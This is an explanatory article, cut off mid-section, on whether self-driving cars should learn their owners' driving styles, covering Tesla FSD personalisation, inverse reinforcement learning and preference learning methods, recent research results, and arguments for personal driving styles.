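# Should a self-driving car learn its owner's driving style?

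## Driving style, and what cars now let their owners choose

Driving style is the set of choices a driver habitually makes where several safe ways of driving exist. For example, two drivers might each come up behind a lorry doing 85 km/h on a motorway with a limit of 110. The next lane has a comfortably wide gap, with another car some way back. One driver signals early and overtakes at a steady 110. The other eases off, settles in behind the lorry and waits for the lane to empty. Neither has done anything wrong. If the second driver follows the lorry for five kilometres, that stretch takes about 48 seconds longer. Some people would gladly accept the delay for a quieter journey, while others would find it maddening.

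A self-driving car faces the same choice, and someone has to decide how the car will make it. Until now, Tesla has used much the same driving logic across its whole fleet, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *马斯克：特斯拉FSD将记住驾驶员操作习惯，实现个性化自动驾驶* (2026). Carmakers have begun to offer personalisation instead, which means changing how a car drives to fit one person, either through a setting the person picks or by learning from how that person behaves. Whether a car should pull out or wait because its owner would have done so is still disputed.

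The lorry scene includes most elements of a driving style: speed, braking, when to change lanes, whether to make room for others, and the distance to the vehicle in front. Engineers usually express that distance as a time gap, the number of seconds between the rear of the vehicle ahead passing a point and the front of one's own car reaching it. At 85 km/h, a two-second gap is about 47 metres, and a one-second gap is half that. The usual scale runs from defensive (larger gaps, lower speeds) to aggressive (smaller gaps, higher speeds), where "aggressive" describes the driving and not the driver's temper.

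Skill is separate from style. A driver who pulls out without noticing how fast the car behind is closing has misjudged the gap, whatever his style. Caution is common among both good and bad drivers.

Obeying the law is also separate from style, at least in principle. Passing the lorry at 130 on that road is an offence, so it is not a matter of style. The distinction is less clear in practice, because many people habitually drive a little over the limit, and some systems permit a speed offset, a margin by which the car may exceed the posted limit. An owner who selects one is both expressing a style, in the everyday sense, and breaking the law.

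### Who is driving

Most cars on sale that can steer and brake for themselves use supervised systems, meaning a human must watch the road throughout and remains the legal driver. An automated system drives without a human having to watch. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a supervised system, at Level 2 on the industry's zero-to-five scale of driving automation. The driver "remains responsible at all times", according to *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026) from Teslarati, a news site that follows the company closely. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* recounts how police in Colorado told a speeding motorist who blamed the software in August 2026 that the driver is responsible.

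In a supervised car, the person whose driving preferences the car follows also pays any traffic fines. More importantly for learning, that person can press a pedal or take the wheel, which gives the car a record of each time they disagreed with its driving.

A fully automated car may never get such a record. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, and the company has begun inviting selected customers to buy one for personal use at $29,990, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). A Cybercab owner cannot take over or show the car how to drive, but could choose a driving style from a menu or perhaps import a profile that an earlier car had learned.

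Tesla intends to move ordinary customers' cars from supervised to driverless operation. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, said in October 2026 that the first of them could join the company's driverless taxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027. According to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*, he also said that the taxis and customer cars would share software, but that customer cars would first have to come under Tesla's fleet management and within its geofences, the mapped boundaries that a driverless car may not cross. Tesla has often missed its schedules for driverless cars, but if it meets this one, habits that a car learned under its owner's supervision could continue to shape its driving when it is unsupervised.

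### Settings, demonstrations and interventions

A setting is the oldest way of giving a car a personal style. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows for the vehicle in front, has long let drivers choose the following distance. A newer example is Tesla's menu for carpool lanes, which many American motorways reserve at busy hours for cars with passengers. IT之家 lists its three options: "Yes" makes the car use such a lane wherever one exists, "No" forbids it, and "Auto" uses the cabin camera to count the occupants and checks the location and time. A setting leaves little doubt about what the owner asked for, but the owner can choose only from the options the manufacturer included.

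The car can instead learn from demonstrations, which are records of a person driving. In October 2019, Hyundai Motor Group announced a cruise control that used machine learning to imitate the owner's driving. The car's camera and radar record how the owner drives by hand, and software sorts the record by following distance, acceleration and how quickly the owner responds to traffic, at different speeds. Hyundai said the system could distinguish more than 10,000 driving patterns and was programmed not to learn unsafe ones, though it gave no figure for what counted as unsafe. Genesis, the group's luxury brand, launched the technology in its GV80 a few months later.

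Hyundai's system is more modest than what Tesla now proposes. It mainly adjusts how the car follows and accelerates, so in the lorry scene it could copy how closely the owner likes to follow the lorry and how quickly they accelerate once the road clears. The owner's decision whether to overtake is harder to copy.

Learning from interventions starts with a car that already drives competently. An intervention is when a driver takes over from, or corrects, a car that is driving itself. Suppose the car stays behind a lorry and its owner steers out to pass. After the tenth time, a system that stores these interventions might reasonably move out on its own.

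If an owner took over once to pass a lorry, the car couldn't tell why. The owner may always prefer to pass, or may have been late for a flight, or the lorry may have been shedding gravel. The steering input looks the same in every case. Tesla recently added a menu that asks drivers for their reason whenever they take over, and IT之家 suggests that the answers may be helping the company decide which faults to fix first. The answers would be just as useful for telling a fault from a preference.

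From the same driving record, a car can learn what type of driver someone is or what they prefer in specific situations. *特斯拉FSD新能力曝光*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, distinguishes the two. Older driver modelling sorts people into types, such as the bold driver who follows closely or the careful one who slows early. Preference learning looks at which option a particular person favours in a particular scene. The article's example is whether a driver behind a slow vehicle changes lanes early or stays put. Learning these specific preferences is more useful, since the same driver can be patient behind lorries and impatient at junctions.

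### Tesla takes away the speed dial

Owners of Tesla's FSD used to be able to set the car's maximum speed. After version 14 arrived in October 2025, Tesla replaced that setting with five preset speed profiles, ranging from Sloth, the most cautious, to Mad Max, the least. According to IT之家, each profile controls how often the car overtakes and changes lanes as well as how fast it goes. SlashGear dates the removal of a cap on speeding to July 2026, but Teslarati's *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over 'speeding'* argued in June for bringing back the maximum-speed setting, so SlashGear either has the month wrong or is describing a related control.

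Many owners disliked the change. According to IT之家, they argued that a profile should decide how the car drives but leave the speed to the person who is liable for it. Someone who wants to pass a lorry promptly but never exceed the limit can no longer set those two preferences separately in a Tesla. Profiles also change from one software update to the next. Some owners complained that Standard had become too fast, while others found Mad Max driving below the limit. An unsuitable speed is a common reason for drivers to take over.

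Elluswamy defended the decision in August 2026, calling the maximum-speed control an "anti-pattern", a programmers' term for a habitual fix that causes more trouble than it cures. The title of Benzinga's *Tesla Is Betting on Smarter FSD Rather Than User Overrides* (2026) sums up the reasoning. On this view, a well-trained car should predict what speed its driver wants, and would need a speed control only if it couldn't. The argument would be easier to accept if the car could already do this, but Tesla has withdrawn the control before the learned substitute is ready, and owners still override the speed by hand.

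Tesla's FSD can exceed the posted speed limit, depending on which driver profile the owner selects, and Sweden's transport administration has objected to its approval in Europe for that reason. In version 15, which began reaching a first group of American customers on 21 November 2026, the profile also affects how closely the car monitors the driver. Tesla's release notes, which Teslarati prints in full, list "decreasing strictness in higher speed driver profiles" among the improvements to driver monitoring. If the owner picks a faster profile, the car therefore checks less strictly that the driver is watching the road. Tesla gives no reason for this in the notes.

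### Cars that remember being corrected

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, described the learned substitute in two replies to owners on X. In June 2026 he said that FSD would soon remember where people like to park. In July he answered a complaint from a well-known Tesla enthusiast, who posts as Whole Mars, that the car kept leaving the carpool lane or the fast lane for slower traffic. Musk said that cars would start to remember each person's specific interventions and adapt to individual preferences.

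He said little else and gave no technical method. 赵 (2026), in *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了！马斯克剧透智驾新进展，正个性化学习车主驾驶偏好*, lists other questions that Tesla had left open: whether two people who share a car would have separate profiles, whether the learning would happen in the car or on Tesla's servers, which models and regions would get it first, and when. Separate profiles would matter in a family car, because a profile averaged over a nervous parent and a hurried one would suit neither.

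Musk also did not mention safeguards. *Tesla'lar artık sahibine benzeyecek*, from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, pointed out that he had not said whether the system would filter out speeding or weaving through traffic. *Otomotivde yapay zekâ kişiselleşiyor*, from the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, warned that a driver who takes over to bend a rule might teach the car that bending it is a preference. Unnamed industry sources told the newspaper they expected Tesla to use the take-over menu to filter out such cases. 华尔街见闻 offers an acknowledged guess that one shared model would handle safe driving and a light layer on top would store each owner's habits.

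Version 15 implements parts of the plan. The car now uses its owner's parking history to choose a space. It also slows when it detects a speed camera, and the driver can cancel the slowdown by pressing the accelerator or switching to a faster profile. If the driver cancels twice at the same camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows there until the owner deletes the entry from a menu.

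The speed-camera feature is about the simplest form of learning from interventions, closer to a list of exceptions than to a model of a person, but it still raises the question that Musk left open. Tesla's notes do not give the speed to which the car slows. An owner who cancels the slowdown twice may be tired of needless braking when the car was already within the limit, or may want to pass the camera too fast, and the car stores the same entry in both cases.

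The release notes for version 15 don't cover the wider promise about interventions. The new route planning learns from the fleet, so it reflects what Tesla drivers do in general. Explicit requests can also still fail. In *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, Nedelea describes an early test drive in which the owner tapped a different parking space on the screen and nothing happened. He had to switch to manual, select the space and start FSD again.

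In November, another owner told Musk that FSD kept refusing to use the carpool lane, and he replied that version 15 should fix that. In July he had treated much the same complaint as a matter of individual preference, but now he was treating it as a fault to repair for everybody. Both answers may be right, because a driver can intervene out of personal preference or to correct a fault. Any system that learns from interventions will need to distinguish the two, and Tesla has published nothing on how its own would do so. The company claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of "critical" interventions, without defining "critical" or giving the starting figure.

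There are three main positions on where this should lead. The first is that a car should brake, follow, merge and overtake as its owner would. The second is that every car should meet a common standard of driving behaviour, whoever owns it, because other people share the road. The third is that owners should be able to choose a personal style within common limits set by public authorities. An owner could have a car that waits behind a lorry or one that overtakes it, but not one that forces the driver in the next lane to brake.

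## How a car learns one person's driving style

A car that replayed the steering and braking from a recorded trip would soon crash, because the same traffic never recurs in quite the same form. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proposed that a machine should instead learn what the human driver is trying to achieve, which is hard to write down. They noted that they could both drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a formula for "driving well".

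A reward function is a formula that scores ways of driving so that the car can pick the one with the highest score. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that earns the most under a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and works out the reward function that would explain it.

### From a recording to a set of weights

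Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs demonstrations of how the owner drives. While the owner is driving, the car logs its own speed and position, and those of nearby vehicles, several times a second. Software then reduces each manoeuvre to a few numbers called features, which typically include speed, time gap to the vehicle ahead, acceleration and jerk. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers notice it as a lurch when a driver stamps on the brake.

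The reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

reward = (w₁ × speed) + (w₂ × time gap) + (w₃ × acceleration) + (w₄ × jerk)

The features are the same for every driver, and the weights differ. Someone who hates being thrown about has a large negative weight on jerk, while someone who can't stand dawdling has a large positive weight on speed. (Nobody wants unlimited speed, so in practice the speed feature often measures how far the car is from the speed the driver prefers.)

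The software finds the weights by trial and error. It starts with a set of weights, simulates how a driver with those weights would drive the same roads, and compares that driver's average features with the averages in the recording. It then adjusts the weights and repeats the simulation until the averages match. For example, if the simulated driver leaves smaller gaps than the real one, the software raises the weight on gaps.

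People don't do the same thing every time, so the software also needs a rule that turns rewards into probabilities. The usual one comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A manoeuvre's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(manoeuvre) = exp(reward of that manoeuvre) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of exp(reward) over every available manoeuvre, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two manoeuvres with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. Many other rules would reproduce a driver's averages. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the greatest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow, to avoid assuming preferences that the recording doesn't support. This rule also makes the weights simple to adjust. For each feature, the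 software changes the weight in proportion to the driver's average minus the model's.

Suppose a driver comes up behind a slow lorry 100 times. Each time, overtaking would save her 10 seconds but require pulling into a tight gap. She overtakes 80 times and stays behind the lorry 20 times. Those are odds of 4 to 1, so under the exponential rule the reward for overtaking must exceed the reward for staying by ln 4, or 1.386. If time saved is the only feature, its weight is 1.386 ÷ 10, or 0.139 per second.

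The software starts with a weight of zero, at which the model overtakes half the time and saves an average of 5 seconds per lorry, whereas the driver saved 8. It then gradually raises the weight, which makes the model overtake more often. At 0.139, the model overtakes 80 times in 100 and its average matches the driver's 8 seconds, so the software stops adjusting the weight.

Abbeel and Ng had matched feature averages without the exponential rule. Their algorithm looks for weights under which the human outscores every way of driving it has found so far. It then computes the best way of driving for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the human's lead is very small. They proved that the result scores nearly as well as the human on the human's own reward function, even though that function is unknown. This is because, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, two drivers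 with nearly the same average features earn nearly the same reward, whatever the weights are. As Abbeel and Ng pointed out, the algorithm can therefore succeed without finding the right weights.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their version on taxi drivers' choice of route, not on gaps or braking. They tracked 25 drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and estimated weights for how much the drivers as a group disliked different turns and types of road. On 7,403 trips left out of training, the software's most likely route matched the real one for 78.8% of the distance, on average. This was a modest improvement on the 72.4% from a model that assumed everyone takes the fastest route. They mentioned personal weights only as an application.

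Markus Kuderer, Shilpa Gulati and Wolfram Burgard applied the method to personal style in 2015, in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*. They proposed that the owner drive the car by hand for a while and let the software fit the weights, because tuning a long list of accelerations and distances manually is tedious and error-prone. They reported that the method reproduced different styles from real drivers' data.

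### One habit, several possible motives

A time weight of 0.139 fits the invented driver's record exactly, but so does a higher time weight combined with a dislike of tight gaps. If she values time at 0.339 per second and each tight gap carries a penalty of 2, overtaking is worth 3.39 − 2 = 1.39, and she again overtakes 80 times in 100.

The two accounts predict different behaviour when the lorry is a little faster and overtaking saves only 4 seconds. She still overtakes in about 64% of cases if she cares only about time, but in 34% if she dislikes tight gaps. A car built on the time-only account would usually pull out and one built on the gap-averse account would usually wait, even though both learned from the same 100 lorries.

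Infinitely many other pairs also work, as long as ten times the time weight minus the gap penalty equals 1.386. If the software starts with both weights at zero and follows the adjustment rule above, it ends up with a time weight of 0.137 and a slight *liking* for tight gaps, of 0.014. The driver entered a tight gap every time she saved time, so the rule slightly raises the weight on tight gaps too. The recording can't show whether she dislikes tight gaps, because she never had a chance to overtake without entering one.

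Seeing her behind another thousand lorries of the same kind would not help the car settle on one pair of weights. But if it also saw her overtake 34 times in 100 when the saving was 4 seconds, only one pair would fit both sets of observations. A few hundred kilometres on one commute may therefore teach the car less than a much shorter but more varied record.

Ng and Russell identified this problem when the method was new, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and called it degeneracy. A large set of reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything always qualifies, because it makes every action equally good. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule breaks ties but provides no new evidence about the driver. A recent textbook, *Principles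 of Robot Autonomy* (2026), still describes the problem as inherently ill-posed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about someone's optimal behaviour does not determine what they want.

All of this assumes that the driver is good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which makes the problem harder. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

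In the lorry example, the driver might intensely dislike tight gaps but misjudge them, so she keeps pulling into spaces she believes are wide. She might even want to arrive late but consistently fail to. No amount of watching her drive would rule out either possibility.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a driver's behavior doesn't reveal what she wants. A driver who wants to be on time and acts to achieve it behaves exactly like one who wants to be late but always acts against her own goal. The second explanation is contrived, but it takes barely any more computer code to describe than the first. The shortest descriptions are useless, such as one in which she wants nothing and simply happens to act as she does. To get a sensible answer, an engineer has to add normative assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone cannot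 supply.

This is a worst-case result, and engineers can still build a useful car because they can safely assume that drivers want to reach their destination. The more common case of a driver who misjudges gaps is harder to dismiss. The exponential rule allows for mistakes but treats them as random, so that large ones are rare and small ones cancel out. A driver who underestimates the speed of approaching cars makes the same mistake every day. A car using IRL would learn this as a preference for small gaps and reproduce it.

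### Copying the actions directly

A simpler approach, called behaviour cloning, copies the driver's actions without inferring the motives behind them. The software trains a network on thousands of recorded moments, each pairing a scene with the driver's steering and pedal movements, so that it produces the same movements in similar scenes.

This approach doesn't require anyone to choose features or solve for weights, and the network can pick up habits that no engineer thought to list. IRL, by contrast, is unstable to train and requires a lot of computation, according to *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025).

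Copying a driver's actions works less well in unfamiliar scenes. One crude method that Abbeel and Ng tested on a grid of squares repeated the expert's action in any square the expert had visited during the demonstrations, and moved at random everywhere else. Modern networks generalise far better, but they have the same basic problem. A small steering error takes the car slightly off the path its owner would have driven, into positions for which it has fewer examples, so its next error is likely to be larger.

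Copying also postpones the ambiguity of motives rather than resolving it. A copier trained on the 100 lorries has learned to pull out about 80% of the time when doing so saves 10 seconds. When the saving drops to 4 seconds, its behaviour will depend on how the network happens to interpolate.

### Asking instead of watching

Two candidate drives can settle what the recording left open. The car, or an app, shows the owner both and asks which they would rather have. The software interprets the answer with the logistic choice formula:

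P(owner picks A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

This is the exponential rule applied to two options, with the advantage that the software can choose the options. It might offer the invented driver a choice between an overtake that saves 10 seconds with a tight gap and one that saves 8 seconds with a wide gap. She picks the tight gap 57% of the time if she cares only about time, and 21% of the time if she is averse to tight gaps.

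The car still learns little from one answer. Suppose the software starts by treating the two accounts as equally likely, and she picks the wide gap. The probability of the gap-averse account rises to 65%. Reaching 95% takes five such answers in a row, even with only two accounts and one feature in dispute. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues addressed this problem in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). Their software composes each pair of drives so that either answer eliminates as many candidate reward functions as possible.

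A preference alone carries much less information than a full demonstration, so in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu asked people which drive they preferred and why. In the example, the answer "because the gap was too small" would distinguish the two accounts almost at once. In Basu's simulations and user studies, these richer questions produced more accurate models of people's preferences than comparisons alone. The thesis also handles preferences that change with the surroundings, by mixing several reward functions and learning what makes the driver switch between them.

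Comparisons also let people ask for driving that they do not do themselves, which they cannot show in a demonstration. Basu turned to comparisons partly because participants in a simulator wanted a car that drove more defensively than they did. But people who watch a clip on a screen do not feel the braking, as they would when demonstrating their own driving.

*STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses preference learning to place each user on a single continuous scale of aggressiveness. It also uses hand-written rules to compare pairs of drives automatically, which spares people the tedium of judging them. But these rules rank drives by someone's definition of aggression and can't determine which drive a particular owner would enjoy. A single scale also misses preferences that vary with the situation.

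### Style as a list of numbers

A network can give each driver a style vector instead of one number or a set of hand-picked weights. The vector is a list of numbers, and people who drive alike get similar lists. The driving software takes the list as an extra input and changes how the car drives based on its values, so one trained system can serve many owners.

MAVERIC, an influential system that Mariah Schrum and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a vector from a person's driving that represents their style. A high-level model uses the vector to tune conventional low-level controllers, which steer and brake the car. Its designers could also adjust the vector, for instance to keep the person's style but make it somewhat less aggressive.

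Style vectors are harder to inspect than weights. An engineer can judge whether a penalty of 2 on tight gaps is reasonable, but the seventh number in a learned vector may have no simple meaning. Style vectors also don't solve the problem of motives, because they summarise how someone drives, including their mistakes.

StyleDrive, a dataset by Ruiyang Hao and colleagues, takes the coarser approach of labelling recorded drives as aggressive, normal or conservative. It contains no driver identities, so a car can learn a type of driving from it but not one person's style. One advantage is that an owner can understand the labels.

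### What a correction tells the car

An intervention resembles a comparison in which the owner has rejected the car's choice. Interventions are easy to collect and come from real traffic, but they do not reveal whether the owner was correcting a fault or expressing a preference, as Tesla's carpool-lane complaints illustrated. The "Lesson Learning" framework, described in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, uses takeovers to tighten a car's safety constraints, whereas *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) treats interventions as evidence of preference.

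The moments when the owner does nothing are at least as hard to interpret. Taking the wheel is a nuisance, so people tolerate a lot before they do it. Suppose the invented driver now owns a car that always stays behind the lorry. Overtaking is worth 1.386 units of reward more to her than staying, but the effort of taking the wheel subtracts, say, 2 units. Under the logistic formula, she takes the wheel in only 35% of cases, although she would overtake in 80% if she were already driving. If the software counted every kilometre without an intervention as approval, it would infer that she prefers to wait.

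A learning algorithm can correct for this if it has information on how much the owner minds taking over. It usually doesn't, and the owner's reluctance surely varies, since a driver with a coffee in one hand will tolerate more before taking over. In a supervised system, the owner may also have done nothing because they weren't watching.

Interventions are also a biased sample. They happen mostly where the existing software drives badly, so the car learns little from them about situations it handles acceptably but not quite as the owner would. The correction may also be a poor demonstration, because someone who grabs the wheel when a gap has become alarming steers more sharply than they would have if they had been driving all along. Interventions therefore work better as a supplement to demonstrations or comparisons than as a replacement.

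### How close the 2026 systems come

In *Driving Like Yourself*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on the same drivers. They put 50 people behind a steering wheel and pedals connected to CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Each person drove four routes of about a kilometre, two of them eight times and two twice, which produced 55 hours of data. The repeated runs show how much one person's driving varies, which anyone claiming to have copied a driver must account for.

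The researchers computed a range of indicators from the recordings and kept the ten on which drivers differed most. These ten numbers form the style vector. The researchers trained a small network to predict the vector from a stretch of driving, then used that network to retrain only the last part of an existing self-driving model, the part that outputs the path. The aim is for the car to match the person's style without having to trace their exact path.

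The measure of success is a style-match score, which compares two collections of style vectors, one from the person and one from the car. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart the collections are, and is zero when they have the same distribution. The score is 1 ÷ (1 + MMD), so a perfect match scores 1.

| What Dong and colleagues compared | Style-match score |
|---|---|
| One driver with the same driver on other runs | 0.941 |
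| Two different drivers | 0.681 |
| A driver and a car trained by IRL | 0.659 |
| A driver and a car trained on preferences | 0.680 |
| A driver and a car trained by direct copying | 0.681 |
| A driver and a car trained by the paper's own method | 0.706 |

The paper's own method scores highest and IRL lowest. Compared with the first two rows, however, even the best method's score is much closer to the stranger's than to the owner's own consistency. By this measure, a car that learned by directly copying its owner is about as similar to the owner as a stranger is. Part of the shortfall may be unrelated to personal style, because the underlying software probably drives unlike any human, which would lower every score involving a car.

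The new method's lead over direct copying is also uncertain. In its main results, the paper gives the method an average of 0.680, not 0.706, and does not explain the difference. At 0.680, the method would only tie with copying. The same results give the car without personalisation a score of 0.665. If that figure is comparable, the new method closed roughly 5% to 15% of the gap between an unpersonalised car and a perfect match, and IRL made the match slightly worse.

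The gain was small, but on the two routes for which the paper reports this figure, the method improved the match for 84% and 76% of drivers. Sorting drivers into types did much worse. The researchers trained one model each for aggressive, normal and conservative drivers and assigned each driver the most similar model. The average match was between 0.61 and 0.62, lower than the unpersonalised car's.

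In a separate test, 50 participants chose between the personalised car and the unpersonalised one. They preferred the personalised car by 76% to 24% on one route and by 72% to 28% on the other. This suggests that small changes in the score can reflect differences people notice. But the test did not include direct copying or IRL, so it can't show that the new method is the best way to personalise a car. Retraining also raised the car's general driving score on these routes from 58 to 70, so some participants may have preferred the personalised car because it drove better overall.

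### A car that takes requests

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates a person's lasting habits from what they want on a given day. Its system is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and text and outputs driving actions. The owner can use the text input to say "I'm tired" or "I'm late for work", and the car responds.

Thirty people drove 20 scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator, including overtaking, merging and yielding to cyclists, and completed a questionnaire about their background and driving history. The researchers trained one network to turn the questionnaire answers into a style vector and another to turn the driving into a vector, with the goal of making the two vectors similar when they came from the same person. After training, the car can estimate a new person's style from the questionnaire alone. This is convenient, but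 the estimate is a guess based on the person's background rather than a record of their habits.

The base model outputs an action, and the personal layer slightly adjusts the speed or steering. The owner's requests change the weights on safety, efficiency and comfort in a reward function. A large language model generates proposed weights from the request and the scene, within upper bounds for each style, and human experts review them. If the owner is in a hurry, efficiency gets more weight and the car allows a shorter time to collision, which is the number of seconds until two vehicles would collide if neither changed course or speed.

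Wang and colleagues measured how well the car matched each person's long-term habits in two ways. For the Alignment Score, they clustered the drivers by their recorded driving, had the car drive 12 test routes in each person's style, and counted how often a classifier assigned the drive to that person's cluster. Two drivers from the training data scored 0.92, or 11 routes out of 12, and two whom the system had never seen scored 0.83. A comparison system that adjusts its weights for speed and comfort scored between 0.25 and 0.58 on the same four people. Ten evaluators also rated how closely the car's driving resembled the person's own on a scale from 1 to 10. Their average ratings were 7.8 to 8.7, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for the other system.

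These results look much better than the ones in *Driving Like Yourself*, but the test is easier. A car passes if its driving is assigned to the owner's cluster, which can include several people, so the score shows only that the car drives like the owner's type of driver. The ratings come closer to measuring how much the car drives like its owner, but the panel had only ten people, and a rating of 8 is hard to interpret without a rating of two real drives by the same person for comparison.

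The car's driving changed visibly on request. Told to drive aggressively, the car averaged 7.7 metres per second, compared with 6.2 when told to drive conservatively, and followed the vehicle ahead at 26 metres instead of 30. Its efficiency score was 19% higher, while the difference was 6% for a StyleDrive-like system that the researchers built for comparison. The car also completed fewer routes successfully when told to drive aggressively, 67% compared with 72%. For one driver whose style was already brisk, an aggressive request in emergency-braking scenes lowered the overall driving score from 95 to 84.

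Neither paper tests how a personal driving style affects other road users. Both record quantities that involve other vehicles, but they use them to describe the car. Dong and colleagues found that drivers differ in time to collision, among other indicators, so a car that copies a tailgater matches its driver better by tailgating. Wang and colleagues end a run when the car collides with something, which catches the worst outcomes. But neither paper reports the braking or delay of the surrounding traffic, so a merge that forces the driver behind to brake hard would go unnoticed if nobody crashed.

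*PersonaDrive* (2026) retrieves recordings of human drivers in similar situations and takes its style from them, so it can change style by searching a different set of recordings, without retraining. It outperformed the other systems in every style tested, but it was always the only styled car in the scene, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The researchers plan to put several cars with different styles into one simulation and let a human drive among them.

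## The case for a car that drives as its owner prefers

Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) argue in *Exploring Personalised Autonomous Vehicles to Influence User Trust* that carmakers design their systems mainly for an average driver. This ignores how much drivers differ, and how much one driver's preferences change with mood and experience. According to *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a research survey, the industry now wants to offer a personal driving experience on top of safety and efficiency. Musk's promise that Teslas will remember their owners' interventions fits that aim.

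Supporters give four reasons for a car to drive as its owner prefers. First, a car has to drive in some style, so someone must choose one. Second, the person inside has a claim to make that choice. Third, any single style will suit some people badly. Fourth, owners will stop using a car whose driving they dislike, and so lose whatever safety it offers. Researchers have put most of their effort into testing the fourth reason.

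### A default is also a style

In the lorry scene, the programmer must choose whether the car pulls out or waits, and both can be safe. Sun and colleagues faced the same kind of choice when they needed a "standard" car to compare with their personalised one. They asked ten traffic police officers in Ningbo, China, how a car ought to drive, and programmed a simulated car accordingly. Even this standard car had a driving style, and a fairly defensive one. It did 40 km/h on a road with a limit of 50, accelerated gently, kept a safe distance and seldom overtook. Some people who tried it complained that it was inflexible and should have gone faster.

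If several driving styles are safe, the manufacturer's taste seems to deserve no more weight than the owner's, and the owner has to ride in the car. But this argument applies only to styles that are equally safe for everyone nearby, and it doesn't show that the owner should choose. A regulator could instead pick one style for every car, perhaps for better reasons than taste.

### The person in the seat

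The owner feels it when the car lurches. In a supervised system, the owner is also responsible for how the car drives. Tesla owners cited this responsibility when they argued for keeping their maximum-speed setting.

Liability is a better reason for slower driving than for faster driving. An owner who risks a fine has good reason to forbid the car to exceed the limit, but being willing to pay the fine does little to justify letting it speed, because the fine does not help a cyclist whom the car hits.

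The owner of a fully automated car would no longer supervise the driving, so their claim to choose its style would rest mostly on comfort, much like a taxi passenger's. A passenger can reasonably ask the driver to take bends more gently, but the driver can reasonably refuse to speed.

### People whom one style serves badly

A brisk merge that one passenger barely notices may make another feel sick. Someone with a painful back may need gentle braking, and an anxious person may need a large gap to other cars. The car's driving style could determine whether these people can use it at all. Ma and Zhang (2021), in *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, found that cautious drivers often took control from an automated car that drove aggressively because they felt uncomfortable, unsafe or anxious.

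Age also affects whether people prefer their own driving style. In an experiment by Hartwich and colleagues, summarised by Ma and Zhang, people rode in replays of their own driving and of someone else's. Drivers aged 25 to 35 were happier with their own, but drivers aged 65 to 84 more readily accepted the unfamiliar one. This supports varying the style from person to person, but it counts against simply copying the owner. A blind owner, who has no driving for the car to copy, would have to pick a style from a menu or ask for one aloud.

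Researchers have mostly not studied the people this argument is about. Sun and colleagues accepted only volunteers at low risk of motion sickness, a sensible precaution in a simulator. Ma and Zhang used a simulator that does not move, and their oldest participant was 39.

### A car that people stop using

Sun and colleagues write that the benefits of automated cars "can only take effect when people use them", and cite an experiment in which uncomfortable acceleration and braking led people to switch back to driving by hand. In a 2026 study from Cranfield University and Jaguar Land Rover, *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, Li, Hu and colleagues also call drivers' willingness to rely on the car a decisive factor in its wider deployment.

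The safety argument for personalisation holds only if the car is safer than its owner, he uses it more when it drives to his taste, and the extra use reduces his risk more than the change of style increases it. Suppose a standard car crashes 40% less often per kilometre than its owner does, but he dislikes it and uses it for only half his driving. His overall crash risk falls by 20%. Now suppose he would use a personalised version for 80% of his driving. If that version is 30% safer than he is, his risk falls by 24%, which is better than with the standard car. If it is only 20% safer, his risk falls by 16%, which is worse. The two cars reduce his risk equally if the personalised one is 25% safer than he is.

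These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones. Researchers have instead measured how often people take over and how much they say they trust the car.

### Telling the car how to drive

The most direct test in a real car comes from Purdue University. In *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2023) equipped a 2019 Lexus with Talk2Drive, a system that lets people tell the car how to drive, either bluntly ("Drive as fast as you can") or by hinting ("I feel a bit motion-sick right now").

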